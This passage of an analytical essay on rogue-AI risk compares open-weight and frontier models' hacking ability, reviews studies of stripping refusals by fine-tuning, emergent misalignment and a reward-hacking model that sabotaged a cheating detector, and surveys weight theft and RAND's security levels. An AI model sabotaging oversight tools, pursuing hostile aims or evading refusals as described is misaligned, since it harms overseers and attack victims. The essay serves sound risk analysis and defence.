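Hacking matters more than most abilities here because a rogue AI could use it to obtain machines and money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI published its first public comparison of open-weight models with the frontier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

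AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Each task tested one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

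The other, longer test required the model to complete a chain of 32 steps without help in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but they suggest that open-weight models trail further behind the frontier on tasks that require carrying out a long plan than on those that require a single skill.

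AISI's overall estimate for the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned against inferring anything about other abilities from this, and against assuming that open-weight models would soon repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026, which were some of the largest it had seen. But it may have slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it hadn't tried hard to get the best out of them.

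Within weeks, Moonshot launched a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that its benchmark results seemed to put it level with US models that were one to seven weeks old, but then questioned that conclusion. UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

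In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

Epoch published the next estimate in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's July range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown.

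Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI calculated that a full-length run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A weaker model that costs a seventieth as much can make many more attempts on the same budget, which makes up for some of its lag when failed attempts have few consequences.

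### What a few months are worth

One way to turn months into ability is to look at a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete about half the time. scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at roughly four months. If open-weight models follow the same curve L months later, their time horizon is 2^(−L/4) of the frontier's. Suppose the best closed model has a horizon of 20 hours (an invented figure):

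| Lag | Share of the frontier's time horizon | Task length if the frontier is at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 10 hours |
| 7 months | 30% | 6 hours |
| 10 months | 18% | 3.5 hours |

With a four-month doubling time, an open-weight model seven months behind the frontier has 30% of the frontier's time horizon. If the doubling time were seven months, it would have half. The same lag is therefore a bigger handicap when the frontier advances faster, though open-weight models are also improving faster.

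A shorter horizon is a major disadvantage in direct competition. In the last section's race to find a security flaw, defenders whose model can handle 20-hour problems will find flaws that a model limited to six-hour problems rarely finds. The optimist can count this as a second advantage for the defenders, in addition to their larger number of chips.

The lag matters less for harms with a fixed difficulty. If breaking into a poorly protected hospital is a five-hour job, a model with a six-hour horizon is good enough, whether or not better models exist. Even an unreliable model may be enough. If Kimi K3's true chance of completing the simulated attack is one in ten, somebody who runs it against 22 separate networks of that kind has about a 90% chance of at least one success. That rate is a very rough estimate from a single success in ten attempts, and real networks have alarms and defenders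 that the simulation lacked. Still, although the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, that lead matters less to an attacker who doesn't mind which network he gets into.

### Better models inside, smaller machines outside

All of these measurements compare models that outsiders can download with closed models that testers can access. Epoch points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. If a company uses a model for three months before anyone outside can test it, a measured lag of four months is really seven. By the conversion above, the outsider's time horizon is then 30% of the company's, rather than the half implied by the published figures.

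Companies that publish weights may also have better models in-house, which outsiders can't use. This supports the optimist's belief that outsiders will be behind, but it also makes an escape from inside a company more worrying, because the escaped model could be more capable than any the company has published.

The best open-weight models need expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on several types of data-centre chip, which few people have at home. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If time horizons double every four months, a model twelve months behind would have an eighth of the frontier's time horizon. So a person with one gaming computer may be much further behind than someone who can rent a few data-centre machines, even though both can download the same files.

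### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Open-weight developers can catch up through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. This saves them much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that many people in the industry believe distillation accounts for a large part of the recent progress in China, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

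Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier on general benchmarks but was far behind at building cyberattacks. This gap is some indirect evidence of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible reason. The public versions of the leading US models have safeguards that limit help with hacking, so a developer who trained a model on their answers would have few examples of successful attacks to copy. But a developer who didn't use distillation and focused on office tasks and ordinary programming might produce a model with the same pattern.

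According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and skills. Post-training can rely on distilled answers, on the model's own practice at problems with checkable solutions, or on both, so the announcement doesn't establish whether distillation produced the gains. It does show that an open-weight developer could improve its model within two months without a new base model. This counts against the idea that a large lead in chips for the first stage of training guarantees a long lag.

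Closed developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and by November DeepSeek was reportedly finding distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and that the gap might now grow to nine. Tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies could also widen the gap, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it couldn't get enough chips. But the nine-month figure was a forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days came a little later. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have finished most of its training before either change took effect, so models released in 2027 should be a better test of how much distillation helped open-weight models keep up.

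If distillation does matter a lot, it also limits how close a follower can get, because a developer can't learn from a model's answers before the model is available. Keeping a new model private therefore delays copying as well as preventing outsiders from using the model directly. Weight theft has no such limit, since stealing an unreleased model would eliminate the lag at once.

The lag can also shrink when leading developers pause training, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026. But a pause of a few weeks can shorten the lag by at most about that many weeks, and followers that rely on distillation also slow down if they have nothing new to copy.

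By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, described the leading closed models as tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, unless Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ran at its most expensive setting. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. So the pauses didn't let open-weight developers catch up, though the gap might have been larger without the pauses.

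A company can also keep training models without releasing them. The published lag then shrinks because the frontier in the charts stops moving, while the company's real lead stays the same or grows. Anyone who used the published lag to judge whether a slowdown had gone too far could be badly wrong.

### The lead in practice: Claude Mythos Preview

AISI, like Pilz and colleagues, treats the leaders' head start as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest attempt to use that time. Anthropic claimed that the model was much better at both finding weaknesses and building exploits for them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

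That jump makes it hard to predict when the preparation time will end. If open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in four to seven months, as they did with earlier models, they would match it between August and November 2026. If they continued along the old trend, they would take about seven months longer and match it between March and June 2027.

Open-weight models were far behind the frontier in July. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%. On the hacking challenges, the two models scored 66% and 39%. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but was still far behind.

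It is harder to tell which frontier models GLM-5.3 matched. Counting back six to seven months from Z.ai's announcement of the model in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Counting back from October, when Epoch published its figure, gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The earlier date seems more likely, because the later one would mean that Z.ai nearly tripled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months through post-training alone. Open-weight models had therefore probably not reached Mythos Preview's level by October 2026, six months after its release, which gave defenders at least that much time.

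How much attackers gain depends on how quickly fixes reach people's machines. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so an attacker no longer has to find it. Epoch tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish changes to its code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

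A model too weak to discover a flaw may still be able to exploit one that a better model has found and somebody has repaired. This reduces the value of a restricted release but doesn't eliminate it, because each fix the privileged defenders publish gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Firefox can update itself on most computers within days, after which the attack no longer works on them. A hospital that takes months to install fixes is worse off. If a weaker model can exploit the flaws before then, the large holders' lead may leave the hospital more exposed than before.

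## Experiments on fine-tuning open-weight models for harm

The comparisons of open-weight and closed models mostly tested each model as its developer released it. An outsider can fine-tune a downloaded model, which might remove its refusals, add a dangerous skill such as breaking into networks, or give it harmful aims that it would pursue without being asked.

Refusals and skill affect how much harm an outsider's system could do, whether or not the operator stays in control. Only harmful aims directly affect whether the system goes rogue. So far, experimenters have found it very easy to remove refusals and much harder to add dangerous skill. They have also produced models that express hostile aims, but none that pursue them for long.

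### What it costs to remove refusals

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used a single GPU to do the same to the small version of Llama 3 in about a minute and to the 70-billion-parameter version in half an hour. The longer run would cost a dollar or two if the GPU costs a few dollars an hour.

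Those models are now obsolete, but nobody has found a lasting fix. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, August 2026) considers models that can withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. It says that even then the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most people wouldn't have to do it themselves, because others have already altered thousands of open-weight text models this way and put many of them online.

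It therefore seems safe to assume that any outsider can get a model that refuses almost nothing. How dangerous this is depends on what the model can do.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In the most thorough public attempt to answer that question, OpenAI researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could before the company published the model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the usual tests, which count how often a released model refuses unsafe requests, have a basic flaw, since a determined attacker would change the model first.

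They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a model of this standard from scratch. Even so, this attacker could spend about as much on chips as the original training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A small state or a rich criminal group fits this description much better than an individual with a grudge.

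Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. They ran it on a system that outsiders don't have, the one OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One kind of malicious fine-tuning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its score on a test of general scientific knowledge held up. The other kind was meant to make the model more capable in a particular field, either biology or hacking.

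The researchers left out the third area that OpenAI tracks, AI's ability to speed up AI research, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training wouldn't get it there. They also didn't test whether the model could copy itself, earn money or avoid a shutdown. The study is about what a person could do with gpt-oss, so it is relevant to rogue AI only where a rogue system would have the same skills.

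### More biology, hardly any more hacking

Most of the biology tests asked harmless questions that call on the same knowledge as making a biological weapon. The main comparison was with o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, which the company had judged to be below its danger threshold. These were the results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss:

| Test | Score of human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
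|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% by consensus | between the two, about level with o3 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% median, 54% upper baseline | below both, and below o3 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong individual | below the experts, below o3 |

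Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the know-how questions, while the model card, which covers the release version, lists o3 first. The difference is too small to matter. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on these tests, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with a web browser.

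The released model had scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser. So although they set out to teach the model more biology, they mainly got it to use what it already knew and look up the rest.

The model's hacking ability improved even less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player has to break into a program or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. On professional-level challenges that it hadn't trained on, it did slightly better than before, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3. Neither model managed to carry out a whole attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

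Removing refusals couldn't improve gpt-oss's hacking results, because the model had never refused a hacking test. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early, which have little to do with hacking. Training on hacking puzzles didn't supply the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, and a rogue AI would need those skills to keep going without an operator.

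An attacker could also simply try more often. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts would be independent if α were 1, but if it were 0.5, a hundred attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. Wallace and colleagues think that a rich attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws in private, but that hundreds of failures on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

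### The case for release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests for absolute risk and concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High when it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

The researchers also considered marginal risk, which is how much risk one more open-weight model adds when others are already available. They compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the four in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models, without advancing the frontier much.

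The other models had not been maliciously fine-tuned or given the same tools as gpt-oss. This strengthens the argument about gpt-oss, since its rivals would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. But it also means an attacker could probably have made those rivals more dangerous than their scores suggest, and nobody had measured by how much.

Marginal risk is a poor guide over a long series of releases. If each developer checks only that its model is barely more dangerous than the best one available, every release can pass even as the models go from harmless to very dangerous over the series. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

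### When the developer is the tester

OpenAI had built gpt-oss to publish it, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. It was also in the best position to run the test, because few outsiders could have spent as much and none had its training system. A weak attempt would have made the model look safer than it was, so the main question is whether the researchers tried hard enough.

METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, assessed the method using an early draft, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations. By its own tally, OpenAI carried out eight of them, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. In one of these changes, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores, and ran the test again.

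The review was intentionally narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether the company should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

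METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. When METR pressed the point, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them. ProtocolQA mattered a lot to the decision because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time. Outsiders can therefore check, at least in principle, whether fine-tuned gpt-oss is generally weaker than o3, but they can't check whether it is below High.

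The study also probably underestimates what a patient attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and their hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They didn't try training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds that the study didn't cover the possibility that a company, such as a biology start-up, heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI's researchers also had to finish before the launch, whereas thousands of people can work on a published model for years.

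### How much of this applies to the open-weight models of 2026

The finding that gpt-oss is below High is very weak evidence about later open-weight models. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable overall as GPT-5, which came out a month after ChatGPT Agent. CAISI measured general ability, not biology, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model had reached High. But it makes it quite likely that some open-weight models of 2026 are at or near High before anyone fine-tunes them for harm.

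The hacking results are out of date. No version of gpt-oss could complete a simulated attack unaided, but Kimi K3 has since completed one in a different simulated network. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

The researchers attribute the small gains from malicious training to the extensive reinforcement learning gpt-oss had already gone through before its release. Many newer models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, malicious training should add little skill to those models too. A released model's score would then be a fair guide to what an attacker could get out of it, and the published capability lags wouldn't greatly understate what outsiders can do.

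There are two reasons to doubt this. Kimi K3 is much weaker at building attacks than its general ability would suggest, so it may have room to improve at hacking that gpt-oss lacked. Z.ai also says it improved GLM-5.2 through post-training alone. Z.ai has expert staff that a criminal gang might lack, but its result suggests that the small effect in OpenAI's experiment was partly due to gpt-oss itself.

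Finding out would require repeating the experiment on the newer models. Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations, and only gpt-oss had documents that mentioned tests with hostile fine-tuning before release. They know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests, though their review of developers' reports stops in October 2025.

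### Narrow training and hostile answers

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning rewarded the model for obeying its user and solving the problems it was given, but didn't give it aims of its own. The closest evidence on whether fine-tuning can do that comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The fine-tuned model's rate on a broader set of questions was about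 6%. The effect was weaker in the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at roughly 5% on the selected questions.

The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a security class, even though the code was the same. So the model seems to learn from what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering. Betley and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to accept harmful requests. These rarely expressed hostile views unprompted, while the model trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests. Removing a model's refusals is therefore a different change from making it hostile, and an outsider can do the first without causing the second.

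In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a much stronger effect in small open-weight models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were hostile, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Someone without much compute could produce such a model, on purpose or by accident.

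But these tests don't require the model to act on a hostile answer, and someone who asks the same question five times may get one answer about enslaving humanity and four ordinary ones. To pursue a goal, an agent has to choose it repeatedly, even when this is inconvenient. If an agent made a hostile choice 20% of the time and its choices were independent, the chance of 20 hostile choices in a row would be about one in 100 trillion. Real choices aren't independent, since an agent reads its own earlier work and may continue in the same way. The true chance could therefore be far higher, but experiments that score single answers can't show by how much.

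The hostility also seems shallow in at least some cases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored good behaviour by training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. They traced much of the problem to a pattern of activity inside the model that they associate with a toxic persona. These results fit a model that is imitating a villain better than one that has acquired a plan.

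*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to harmful action. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked, and it learned to cheat. When they later asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting such cheating. This is worse than a nasty remark because the model's action served a purpose nobody had given it. But each trial was one short task set up by the researchers, so the results don't show whether the model would have kept up the sabotage for weeks or looked for a way off the company's computers.

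Sabotage of this kind is also more worrying for the large compute holders than for outsiders. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model started cheating in a company's real training tasks, with no attacker involved. An outsider who wants a system with a harmful goal can more easily write the goal into the agent's instructions. The agent then needs the persistence and skill to pursue it, which emergent misalignment doesn't provide.

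### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If a model never learns something, an attacker can't recover it by removing refusals. Developers can try to ensure this by filtering dangerous material out of the text used in the first and longest stage of training. In their survey, Casper and colleagues consider this one of the more promising defences, and cite several experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one experiment, which several of the survey's authors worked on, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

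OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same cut. Once they had removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology, so the cut had no visible effect. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on half of a large collection still learns most of what it would from the whole. OpenAI published too little about its filter for anyone to tell whether a stricter one would have worked.

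Filtering works best on an entire field of science. Casper and colleagues report that it does much less for narrow topics within a field, and for simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It therefore protects against dangerous knowledge but not harmful aims. They also note that a model which knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them if somebody gives it a textbook or scientific paper. An agent with a web browser might find such material on its own, although nobody seems to have tested whether a large model without the background knowledge would search as well as one that has it.

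Hacking is a particularly difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If a developer removed everything useful for breaking into computers from its model, the model would also be worse at programming, and few customers would want that.

### Weights that resist alteration

The other main defence is tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a finished model hard to modify for harmful uses. Some methods train the model against simulated attacks so that hostile fine-tuning makes slow progress. Others try to remove a model's existing knowledge of a dangerous subject.

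Papers introducing these methods often report that the protected models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Independent tests have found much less resistance. Casper and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and erasure usually fail within dozens of steps, and that the best result to survive outside testing is several hundred steps. Methods that resist for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A method may also stop the attack it was developed against but fail against a slightly different one. Few people have tested these defences against ways of altering a model other than fine-tuning.

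Some researchers have tried planting false beliefs instead, so that a model would confidently give wrong instructions for something dangerous. Casper and colleagues say these edits generalise unreliably and can affect other things the model knows.

No method can withstand enough further training, so the realistic aim is to make an attack expensive. Raising the cost from two dollars to a few thousand would stop many casual users, but it would do little against the attacker in OpenAI's study, who has millions. Even a cost of a few thousand dollars looks a long way off, and developers have little commercial reason to work toward it. Of the ten models the survey reviewed, six came with at least a brief description of data filtering or similar curation, and none came with any mention of tamper-resistant training. Developers may, however, use methods they don't write about.

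Even if a defence worked for biology, a rogue AI would still have most of the abilities it needs, such as programming, using tools and carrying out long plans. People download open-weight models for these same abilities.

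## The record of weight theft and the security assessments

Fine-tuning has so far added little dangerous skill to models people can download. An outsider who wants a much more capable model has to steal one or wait for somebody to publish one. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. But outsiders have obtained less closely guarded weights at least twice, and they regularly use other people's models without permission.

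### Weights, access and know-how

Press reports often conflate weight theft with other kinds of intrusion. Someone who steals the weights has a copy that the developer can't take back. Unauthorised access, perhaps through a stolen password, lets an intruder use a model that still runs on someone else's machines, and the owner can end that access by changing the password.

Criminals already steal access to AI models on a large scale. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Many came from people looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack agent, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to find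 new targets, break in and install cryptocurrency-mining software, running for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The victim would have paid for the computing. An agent like this stops when the victim closes the connection, but its operators can switch it to another exposed model.

Thieves may also take code, documents or ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such know-how is scattered across files and people's heads, and that an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. Because whoever gets it still has to train a model, it is most useful to a rival company or a state with large data centres, and nearly useless to a criminal with a few rented chips.

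Distillation isn't theft of the weights either. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models.

### Two leaked models and a guessed address

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to academics, officials and other researchers, deciding on requests case by case. Within weeks, a user of the online forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown requests, but forum members said they were already running LLaMA on their own computers. In July 2023, Meta published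 the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the leak gave outsiders a head start of about four months.

The second case involved Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face. On at least one test it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. The file was a quantised copy of an old model, with its weights stored less precisely so that it would run on smaller machines. It also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model. Mensch doesn't seem to have asked Hugging Face to remove the model, but he commented on its page that the poster might consider giving credit.

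Meta and Mistral had given out copies of their weights, and in each case somebody passed one on. Neither leak seems to have required anyone to break into the developer's network. These cases are good evidence that weights leak when a company gives them to many people, but much weaker evidence about a company that keeps every copy in its own data centres, as the developers of the leading closed models mostly try to do.

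The most prominent incident involving a leading closed model was a theft of access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address, partly from information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

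The users never had the model's weights, although Fortune (2026) described the model as "leaked". They used it regularly, though not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The model stayed on hardware that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so they could still cut off the users' access. But the users had access until at least the time the story was published, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had missed them. A group with worse intentions could have done a lot of damage in that time.

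### Why a theft might stay secret

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, asked five AI companies for details of every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and noted that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are publicly known. Companies probably don't routinely publish such attempts, since Khanna had to ask about them.

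A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, because the developer would close the security gap if it found out, and the state might want to use that gap again. The developer might also never notice the theft. RAND observed in its 2024 study of weight security that the most skilled intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the intruders spent about 14 months inside American companies and government departments before anyone caught them.

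The lack of reported thefts is therefore less reassuring about states than about criminals. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone initially sees a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and thinks the public would hear about such a theft one time in ten. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 28%. Suppose they also start at 30% for criminals, but think the public would hear about those thefts eight times in ten, because criminals tend to sell what they steal, demand a ransom or show off. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 8%.

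A developer could catch a careless thief by training its model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. If the developer typed the phrase into a suspicious new chatbot and got that answer, it would know where the weights had come from. But this wouldn't work on a copy that the thief ran only in private, which is how an intelligence agency would probably use a stolen model.

### RAND's five security levels

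Since the record of thefts is so uninformative, it makes sense to look at the defences as well. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere, and compiled a list of 38 methods that a weight thief could use. The methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
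- going around the main security system
- attacks specific to AI, which for RAND include distillation
- unusual ways into data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states and similarly capable institutions. RAND stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

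RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop, and listed the measures that a company would need at each level:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | none specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | none specified |
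| 3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | two |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | four |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | eight |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach Level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the measures in Level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states.

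RAND's Level 4 includes slowing the connection out of the machines that hold the weights. This relies on the files being large. If a model takes up two terabytes (an illustrative figure), a thief could copy it in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the company far more time to notice. Some experts considered this extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and too disruptive to normal work. Quantising the model would weaken the protection, because a copy a quarter of the size would take only about six days at the slower speed.

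### How well the laboratories protect their weights

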